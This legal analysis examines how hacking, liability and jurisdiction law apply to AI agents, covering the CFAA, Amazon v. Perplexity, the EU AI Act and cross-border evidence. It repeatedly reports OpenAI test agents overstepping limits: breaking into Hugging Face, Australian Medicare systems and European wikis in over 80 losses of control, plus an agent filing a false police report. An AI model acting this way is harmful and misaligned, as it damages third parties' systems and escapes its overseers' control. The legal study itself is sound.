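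A similar gap appears when agents break into computers. The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its central offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, that AI agents are testing this assumption, and that Congress may need to act.

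OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though no one at OpenAI told them to. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). He also doubts that changing the law would help, because such laws are meant to apply to all technologies alike.

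In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, see a possible case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. The lawyers argue that it may be reckless to switch off a powerful model's safeguards and test its hacking skills while it is connected to the internet. Victims can also sue under the act. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the act against people who use AI for illegal access.

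The weak point in their argument is that the clause they rely on requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. They cite two cases to get around this. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld Morris's conviction after his program copied itself across a network and did more damage than he had intended. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had damaged a car's system. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche sent its update to the cars, whereas OpenAI tried, badly, to keep its agents away from other people's computers.

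Another argument is that a company that has seen its agents break out several times knows what will happen next. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly say it didn't know. This is persuasive evidence that a company knew of the risk, but intent usually requires more, such as near certainty that the result will follow. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control show that it knew of the danger, but they would suggest near certainty only if a large share of similar tests had gone the same way.

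At a Senate hearing around the end of September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like a criminal indictment that included the defendant's confession.

Ohm's exercise shows that the evidence of what happened is very strong. It also supplies the one element that the real case lacks, a human employee whose intention the law can treat as the company's. In the real case, prosecutors would have to find that intention in OpenAI's staff, so an email showing that someone understood the June 27 alert and let the test continue could be more useful to them than a million lines of the agents' activity.

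### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before asking about intent, a court may have to decide who accessed the computer. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for users. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. It alleged that the agent entered customers' password-protected accounts in breach of Amazon's terms and without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

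In March 2026 a federal district court temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon. It relied on a 2016 decision that users' permission was not enough to restore a company's access to Facebook after Facebook had revoked it. The judges who heard Perplexity's appeal were less sure which comparison to use. According to a news report on Stockopedia, one said that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", and another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

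On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's main reason, that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The agent worked through the browser on the user's own computer, so the court thought the user had accessed Amazon. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, including tort.

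On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Yona (2026). On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The underlying lawsuit continues in the district court.

Wu argues that this reasoning will not last, because many agents now run on the AI company's servers. Two agents could make the same purchase for the same customer and leave almost identical logs, but the "accessor" might be the customer in one case and the AI company in the other. He would ask whom the agent was acting for. A company whose agent follows a user's directions would share the user's permission, unless the company used the visit for its own purposes.

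His test suits shopping better than one based on a server's location, and a log containing the user's instructions would be good evidence for applying it. But the test also exposes the user to legal claims. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks where Perplexity's users stand if Perplexity is not responsible, since Amazon might bring claims against them. At Hugging Face there was no outside user. If the agents were tools, they were OpenAI's, doing a task OpenAI had given them. That would help to show that OpenAI accessed the servers, but not that it meant to.

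### Theories for agents without intentions

Many laws depend on what an actor intended, and current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, so companies might escape liability by using AI. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the people and organizations that design, deploy and use the software should be responsible. They want courts to use the law's existing objective standards. A court can require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that an actor intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts.

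In the invented case, a court would compare the transfer with what a careful clerk would have done, and hold the companies behind the agent to that standard. The log would become much more useful, because the court could judge the recorded conduct without looking for a state of mind. This approach suits compensation better than punishment. Most people would accept that a company should repay $60,000 because its software behaved unreasonably, but fewer would send an employee to prison for it. The approach also leaves courts to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user is liable.

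Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving the agent itself legal duties in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would loyally commit crimes for their owners. They argue that developers should design agents to refuse orders that would break at least the most important laws, and that the law should require this in some sensitive roles, such as government work. Under this scheme, an agent could have duties without having rights or becoming a full legal person.

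If agents had legal duties, an agent could break the law, and a log could come close to proving that it did. But the agent has no money and can't usefully go to prison. Someone would still have to decide which person or company pays for the breach, so these duties would work better for preventing harm than for assigning liability. They would also give courts a standard for judging the developer, which would have a hard time defending an agent it had never trained to refuse theft.

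### The suits against OpenAI

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident mostly avoid the question of whether an agent can intend anything. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. The law lets plaintiffs treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice. LASST relies on the state's anti-hacking statute, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

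LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Willful blindness generally means a person believed a fact was highly likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. LASST points out that OpenAI disabled safeguards and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. The missed warnings could support a claim of willful blindness, but they could also show only that staff were careless. LASST also cites section 1714.46, which stops OpenAI from blaming the agents but doesn't prove what its staff knew.

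LASST wasn't the victim, and Hugging Face isn't a party to the case. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says it meets this requirement because it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack, and the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST seeks an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

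In November, LASST's founder joined the lawyers for four other nonprofits in a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

California's lawsuit of November 16 faces fewer obstacles, because the state doesn't have to show that it lost money and doesn't need the anti-hacking law. The California Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. One of the state's theories is that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it tested its models under strict control. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that the public was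 likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

The other theory is public nuisance, an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right the public shares. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In 2017 a California appeals court used public nuisance to hold paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was dangerous. But lead paint was already in many thousands of homes. The state will have to persuade a court that the incidents so far, together with the risk of future break-ins, interfere with the public's rights in a comparable way.

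Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of profits from them, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the total would be $400,000. If the court instead counted each person who saw a misleading promise about safety, and a million Californians had seen one, the total would be $5 billion. The agents' logs would matter for counting losses of control, and OpenAI's marketing records would matter for counting the people who saw the promise.

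### When several parties share the blame

In the invented case, a jury might decide that the furniture maker was 50 percent at fault, the developer 30 percent and the payment company 20 percent. Their shares of the $60,000 would be $30,000, $18,000 and $12,000. California generally makes wrongdoers jointly liable for financial losses, so the supplier could collect the full amount from any one of them. That company could then try to recover the others' shares. Where the law makes each defendant pay only its own share, the supplier would have to win against all three to be repaid in full.

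The employee would probably pay nothing in practice. A careless employee can be personally liable, but the employer is usually liable too and is the better one to sue. An individual who runs an agent at home is both the user and the deployer, and has no employer to cover the loss.

Contracts can move the cost again, because a developer's terms may require customers to reimburse it for claims that arise from their use of the agent. The supplier never agreed to those terms and isn't bound by them, but the furniture maker could end up paying the developer's $18,000. Neither the log nor the jury's verdict would show who finally paid.

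The European think tank interface calls this the problem of "many hands" and adds that an agent's unpredictability makes it hard to show that anyone could have prevented the harm. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) thinks the remaining gaps in liability are especially serious for model developers. Srinivasan notes that the EU's AI Act also divides duties between providers and deployers, which leaves gaps when an agent does something nobody considered during design.

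A legislature can reduce the problem by naming a responsible party in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which interface cites as an example, moves liability from the person in a self-driving car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. This is easier for cars than for AI agents because the government authorizes each type of vehicle and knows which company is responsible for it. No one authorizes most AI agents, and the same agent may be used for tasks as different as paying bills and writing software.

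Britain also has a simpler rule for people injured by self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to work out whether the sensor or the software failed. A similar rule for payment agents would let the timber supplier get its $60,000 back while the insurer, which has more money and better experts, argued over the log.

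## Which country's courts and regulators have power

The timber supplier's dispute belonged in California, but an agent can reach a computer on another continent as easily as a nearby one. If it causes harm there, the victim needs a state with jurisdiction over whoever is responsible. Jurisdiction consists of three powers: to make rules that apply to someone, to decide a case about them, and to enforce the decision.

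A country's law can apply to a person whom the country has no power to arrest. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people on the Turkish ship. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey over France's objection, because the collision's effects occurred on a Turkish ship. The court also held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could therefore apply its law to a Frenchman at sea, but could arrest him only because he had come ashore. A person who runs an AI agent can cause harm in a country without entering it, so that country may have no opportunity to arrest them.

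### Where an agent acts

Suppose a man in Brazil rents a server in Ireland to run an agent that uses a Californian company's model. He asks the agent for a list of dentists in Vienna. The agent breaks into one clinic's booking system and deletes a week of appointments.

| Country | Link with the break-in | What its authorities could do most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The operator lives there and typed the instruction there | Try him and collect what he owes |
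| Ireland | The agent's software ran there | Seize the server and its log |
| United States | The model provider is based there | Order the provider to produce its records |
| Austria | The clinic lost its appointments there | Apply Austrian law and hear the clinic's claim |

A good log could identify the machine that took each step, but not which country has jurisdiction, because different legal rules depend on different facts. The machine's location may also be an accident, since cloud companies move work between data centers according to price and demand. Even if the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Perplexity's, the user's location may not be the only one that matters, just as someone who fires a rifle across a border can break the law in both countries.

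Lawyers had a similar argument about the early internet. David Johnson and David Post argued in *Law and Borders* (1996) that online activity had broken the link between a person's location and a government's power, and needed its own rules. Jack Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) that internet users are still people in real places, and that states already had rules for conduct that crosses borders. Courts have mostly done what Goldsmith expected. Agents add a difficulty because the operator may not choose which country an agent reaches, or ever learn which one it was.

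Even the victim's location can be hard to establish. From May 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a bulletin board. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026). That headline calls the site German, but *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Helmut Leitner runs it from Graz, Austria, and that four of the six affected wikis share the same Austrian installation. A German court would have much less reason than an Austrian one to hear a claim about the damage.

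### American courts

To hear a case, an American court needs personal jurisdiction, a sufficient link between the defendant and the place where the court sits. A company can be sued on any claim where it is "at home", normally the states where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so Leitner could sue it in California over damage in Graz. The judge could still dismiss the case if an Austrian court were available and much more convenient.

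Elsewhere, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant directed its conduct at the state, that the claim relates to that conduct, and that it is fair to make the defendant appear there. *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) made this easier to show for online conduct. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy sportswear from a California shop. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, secretly installed tracking files on his phone and used the data to build a profile of him.

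Shopify replied that it treated customers the same way everywhere and had not singled out California. The Ninth Circuit, sitting with 11 judges, rejected this defense. Shopify allegedly knew that the phone was in California when it installed the files, and the court thought this was enough for jurisdiction there, even if Shopify did the same to phones in every other state. The one dissenting judge objected that jurisdiction would now depend on where the phone was.

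An agent's operator could be in a weaker or stronger position than Shopify, depending on the instruction. If the man in Brazil asks for dentists in San Diego and his agent breaks into a clinic there, he has clearly directed activity at California. If he asks only for "dentists" and the agent happens to pick San Diego, he can say that the link to California is a coincidence. The agent's log may show that it read the clinic's address before breaking in. A court would then have to decide whether the agent's knowledge counts as the operator's. *Briskin* doesn't settle this, because Shopify had designed its software to detect where customers were.

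In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how far Congress can extend the jurisdiction of federal courts. Americans injured in attacks abroad, and relatives of people killed, had sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority. Similar cases had failed earlier because the attacks had too little connection with the United States. Congress responded in 2019 with a law that treats the two organizations as consenting to jurisdiction if they make certain payments connected with attacks on Americans or conduct certain activities in the United States.

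The Court upheld the law. The constitutional limits on state courts exist partly to stop one state from intruding on another, and the Court held that the same limits don't bind the federal government, which is responsible for foreign affairs. Congress could therefore probably let Americans sue foreign operators whose agents harm them, even if the operators never aimed at any particular state. But *Fuld* doesn't help victims until Congress passes such a law. The Court declined to say how far Congress could go, and stressed that the 2019 law was narrow and dealt with terrorism.

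If a victim sues a foreign defendant under federal law and no single state has jurisdiction over that defendant, a federal rule lets the court count the defendant's links with the whole country. This could help a victim who sues under the CFAA, the main American hacking law.

The act also illustrates the separate power to make rules. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The CFAA expressly covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications. American prosecutors could therefore bring a case over a break-in at such a computer in Australia or Austria, if they could prove the intent the act requires.

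### European courts

The European Union's Brussels I regulation determines which country's courts can hear a civil case. A defendant who lives in an EU country can be sued there. A person claiming compensation for a wrong can also sue in the place "where the harmful event occurred". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in 1976, after a French mine had discharged salt into the Rhine and a Dutch plant nursery said the water had damaged its crops. The court let the nursery choose between suing where the mine released the salt and suing where the damage happened.

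If the man who ran the agent lived in Dublin, the Vienna clinic could use this rule to sue him in Austria. But he lives in Brazil, so Brussels I mostly leaves jurisdiction to Austria's own law. Austria lets people bring a financial claim against a foreigner in a place where he has assets, as long as the assets aren't disproportionately small compared with the claim. The clinic would want to know whether he has an Austrian bank account, which the agent's log is unlikely to show.

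The same national rules would apply if Leitner sued OpenAI's American companies. He could also sue OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in Austria under Brussels I, but he would then have to show that the Irish company, and not just its American parent, was responsible for the tests.

A second regulation, Rome II, determines which country's law the court applies. This is generally the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect losses appear. Exceptions apply if, for example, both sides live in the same country or the case is clearly more closely connected with a different country. Rome II does not cover defamation or privacy claims, so it would not have helped determine which law applied to an article like the one about Scott Shambaugh.

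Rome II suits agents fairly well, because the judge doesn't have to decide where the software was running. If an agent deletes appointments in Vienna, Austrian law is likely to apply whether the agent ran in Ireland or Singapore. Purely financial loss is harder to place. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that a country's courts don't have jurisdiction merely because a loss appears in a bank account there. An operator may also be unable to know in advance which country's law will apply, though this objection is weaker if the operator let the agent act freely.

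### The reach of the EU AI Act

A regulator needs a rule that covers the company before it can ask for a log. The EU's AI Act covers three groups of companies that matter here:

- Providers, roughly the developers, that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based.
- Deployers located in the EU.
- Providers and deployers outside the EU, if people use the output of their AI system in the EU.

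The rule on output is the most relevant to a foreign agent, and the least clear. It clearly covers a bank in Paris that pays a company in India to score loan applicants with AI. The Act's introduction gives this kind of outsourcing as the reason for the rule and refers to output that the company intends for use in the Union. The binding text does not mention intention. If a wiki edit in Graz counts as output that someone in Austria used, the rule could cover almost any agent that writes to a European website. If intention matters, the rule would not cover most agents that write to one by mistake.

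A broad reading of the Act would protect European victims better, but it would also impose European duties on a hobbyist in Brazil who never had Europe in mind. The effect could be small, since many of the Act's duties concern high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and using an agent to compile lists of dentists isn't one of them.

The Commission has power over OpenAI even without the rule on output, because OpenAI sells its models in Europe. It has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. OpenAI could still argue that the Act exempts research on unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

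The Act also tries to give regulators a contact inside the EU. A provider based elsewhere must appoint an authorized representative there before it puts a general-purpose model or a high-risk system on the EU market. For a general-purpose model, the representative must check that the provider has prepared the technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years, give the Commission's AI Office information on request and cooperate with its inquiries. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why.

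A representative solves the problem of finding a company's address, but the documentation describes how the developer built and tested the model and doesn't include a full log of what an agent did on a particular afternoon. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from appointing a representative, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A foreign deployer doesn't need one either, so the man in Brazil would have no representative in Europe even if the Act covered him.

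### Responses to OpenAI's agents abroad

OpenAI's agents affected computers in several countries. Stanciuc reports that California's lawsuit mentions incidents at DseWiki, the software library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, and Australian government websites. Several authorities had some power over OpenAI, for different reasons.

| Authority | Link with OpenAI | Main rule | Response by early December 2026 |
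|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Subpoenas and a lawsuit |
| European Commission | OpenAI sells its models in the EU | AI Act | Informal inquiries |
| Australian government | Agents entered government computers in Australia | Criminal Code | A review and plans for new laws |
| Austrian courts | Agents disrupted a wiki in Graz | Austrian law on compensation | Can act only if someone sues |

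California has the simplest case for jurisdiction, because it is suing OpenAI, a local company, over decisions made largely at the company's headquarters. Foreign victims may gain little money from the suit, since the civil penalties would go to public funds in California. They could gain more from a court order requiring OpenAI to change its tests.

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in early September that the Commission had received an incident report about the wiki and was "looking into it", according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

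The small harm to each site may be one reason for caution. Researchers found traces of the same agents on more than 20 other websites, including the link shorteners of several universities. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, quotes Reuters' description of the behavior as "closer to spam" than to hacking. Leitner could claim for the time he and his moderators spent on repairs, but an international lawsuit would cost far more. When an agent does a little damage in many countries, no single victim or authority has much reason to act, even if the total is large.

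Australia had a stronger reason. In June an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates this to the early morning of June 19, which was still June 18 in California. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had read patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor.

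OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told Australia on September 10 by emailing an address where the public reports security problems. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Until then, Australia could not use its power over what happened on its own computers, because the only detailed record was across the Pacific.

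Albanese promised "legal consequences" (Hall, *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, 2026). His government's inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). OpenAI then apologized and admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026).

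The location of the conduct was probably not the legal obstacle, because Australia's computer offenses can apply to conduct entirely abroad if it has a result in Australia. But the basic offense of unauthorized access requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorized, which leaves the same gap that American prosecutors face. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

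On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One is to consider a new "failure to prevent" offense for companies that develop a model that does harm and don't take reasonable steps to stop it. This would deal with the lack of intent. The government also plans a regulator that can penalize companies for failing to report incidents quickly, which would deal with the months of silence.

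Neither would bring OpenAI's staff or records to Australia. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* addresses this indirectly by recommending encouraging leading AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. A company with an office and staff in the country has more to lose there. But the government also becomes more eager to keep the company, which may make it less willing to use that leverage.

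### Getting logs from another country

Police in Vienna can't search an office in San Francisco, because they would be exercising Austrian power on American territory. The traditional alternative is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. The Austrian authorities send a request to the US Justice Department, whose lawyers check it and may ask for more detail. An American prosecutor then takes it to a judge. A request for the contents of someone's messages has to meet the American standard of probable cause. The company gives the records to the American authorities, who send them to Vienna.

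A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about 10 months on average to answer such requests. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have destroyed them long before the answer came. Under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that Austria, Australia and the United States have all joined, a state preparing a full request can first ask the other state to have the data quickly preserved for at least 60 days.

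Mutual legal assistance is for criminal cases, but people with civil claims can use section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, which lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign proceeding. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the chipmaker AMD could use the section to seek documents from its rival Intel for a European Commission investigation. Judges can refuse such requests, and the court that reconsidered AMD's request did so. If Leitner sued in Austria, he could still ask a court in San Francisco for OpenAI's logs of the wiki edits.

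Governments have created faster ways to obtain criminal evidence across borders. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 followed a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. The Act requires American service providers to hand over data under their control wherever they store it. It also allows agreements that let a foreign government send orders straight to American providers, without going through the Justice Department each time. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in January 2024.

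Australia's agreement would be useful against a scammer in Melbourne who runs an agent on an American company's model. It fits the Medicare case badly, for three reasons:

- Australia may not use the agreement to target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States.
- It covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and Australia's basic offense of unauthorized access carries two.
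- It covers data that a company holds as a provider of services to the public. OpenAI's records of its own internal tests are hard to describe that way.

So Australia might have needed the slow route to compel OpenAI to produce its logs. OpenAI did offer a briefing and "supporting evidence" in its September email, and nothing in the agreement prevents a company from sharing its own test records. But Australia would have to rely on whatever evidence OpenAI chose to share, as METR did at first.

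The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, is the fastest of these systems on paper. A court or prosecutor in one member state can send an order directly to a service provider's establishment or legal representative in another. The provider normally has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't comply. Investigators can ask for a customer's name in any criminal case, but they can order messages and most traffic data only for more serious offenses or certain computer crimes.

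Austrian police could use the regulation to get the agent's log from the company that rents out the server in Ireland. A model provider might argue that it isn't covered, because a company that processes users' data falls under the regulation only if storage is a defining part of its service. An American provider could also face a conflict of laws, because American law generally forbids it to give the contents of customers' communications to a foreign government without an agreement under the CLOUD Act, and the EU doesn't have one. The provider can raise this objection before a European court, which would delay disclosure well beyond the 10-day deadline.

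These agreements also leave out most countries. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is meant to fill that gap. States that join it must have a contact point available day and night, and must help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that has no treaty with Ireland or Australia could then use the convention to ask either of them for a log.

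Human rights groups and technology companies object to the convention's breadth. A government that punishes criticism of its leaders with four years in prison could use the convention to ask for a critic's messages, including what they typed to an AI agent. The convention lets a state refuse if it has good reason to think the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Opponents reply that it doesn't require refusal, and that governments with similar views could help each other quietly. Companies also worry that security researchers could face charges for testing systems without permission.

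About 70 states and the European Union signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th state ratifies it, and by early 2026 far fewer than 40 had done so. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, did not sign in Hanoi.

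## Enforcing a decision against someone abroad

If a company ignores a fine, the regulator can usually seize what the company owns in the regulator's own country, but needs help from foreign courts to take anything elsewhere. A person who wins compensation has the same problem. Either may collect nothing even if they know exactly what happened and who was responsible.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, copies photos of faces from the internet into a database and sells searches of it, mainly to police forces. It claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos. European regulators identified the company easily, and several fined it for breaking the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the British version.

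| Country | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | May 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 |
| France | €20 million | October 2022 |
| France | €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision | 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | Decided in May 2024, announced that September |

Without the British fine, the total is €95.7 million. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) reported in April that Clearview had paid nothing. In October, the Austrian privacy group noyb said the company was still ignoring the European decisions.

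Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty lets EU countries collect such fines in the United States. Delivering the decisions was also difficult. The Greek regulator sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, which reported in September 2024 that nobody had come to collect it. Italy tried the same route and got no reply, so its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator didn't expect to be paid and had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic value.

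The GDPR requires a foreign company like Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, but Clearview never did. The EU's AI Act relies on a similar duty for foreign AI providers. A representative makes it easier to deal with a company that wants to sell in Europe, but a company with nothing to lose there can ignore this duty along with its other obligations.

Fines also go unpaid for reasons other than distance. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Many of the companies have large offices in Dublin, but an Irish court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and appeals can take years. Still, a company headquartered in Dublin will probably have to pay if it loses. Similarly, Reddit must pay a British fine of £14.47 million in full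 after withdrawing its appeal, according to *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn* (Wraight, 2026).

Clearview did challenge the British fine, and in 2023 a tribunal decided that the UK's Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company. On October 6, 2025, the Upper Tribunal allowed most of the Commissioner's appeal and found that British data protection law applied. The case was due to return to the lower tribunal, but in December Clearview received permission to appeal again, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

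The Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. British law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring people's behavior in the UK. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone, and argues that work for foreign police and security agencies falls outside the law. The campaign group Privacy International replied that a private company can't claim an exemption meant for states (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). If Clearview loses, the lower tribunal still has to consider the company's other objections to the fine, and Britain would then have the same trouble collecting as Greece.

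Clearview has spent years fighting an order it could probably ignore. It told the court that having to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Its customers are mostly public bodies, which may care whether a court has ruled against their supplier.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden fined its police authority 2.5 million kronor for using the software. The Dutch regulator banned use of the software in the Netherlands and threatened "hefty fines" for companies that work with Clearview, according to Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024). Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, but customers elsewhere can still search for the European faces in its database.

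Even American plaintiffs, who could sue Clearview at home, didn't get cash up front. People whose faces were in the database brought a class action, mainly under an Illinois privacy law. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so they settled for a 23 percent stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million. A federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025. Clearview was close to judgment-proof, which means having too few reachable assets to pay what a court orders. A small company that runs harmful AI agents could be in the same position, wherever its victims sue.

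### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to foreign websites with significant numbers of British users. The American forum 4chan tells advertisers that about 7 percent of its more than 20 million monthly visitors are British. In April 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, asked for 4chan's assessment of the risks from illegal content. When 4chan didn't supply one, Ofcom fined it £20,000 and then added £6,000 in daily penalties.

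In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for not checking users' ages to keep children away from pornography. 4chan refused to pay. When Ofcom sent another demand, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

4chan and the company behind another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. On September 15, 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because Ofcom is part of a foreign government and so is immune from most American lawsuits. He wrote that the companies were treating American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

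The companies lost, but the judge's opinion suggests that being in the United States would still protect them. Both operate entirely there, so Ofcom would probably need an American court to collect any penalty. The judge observed that American courts generally don't enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and don't have to enforce foreign penalties at all. The judge didn't have to decide either point, but both reflect established American law. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, quotes these passages.

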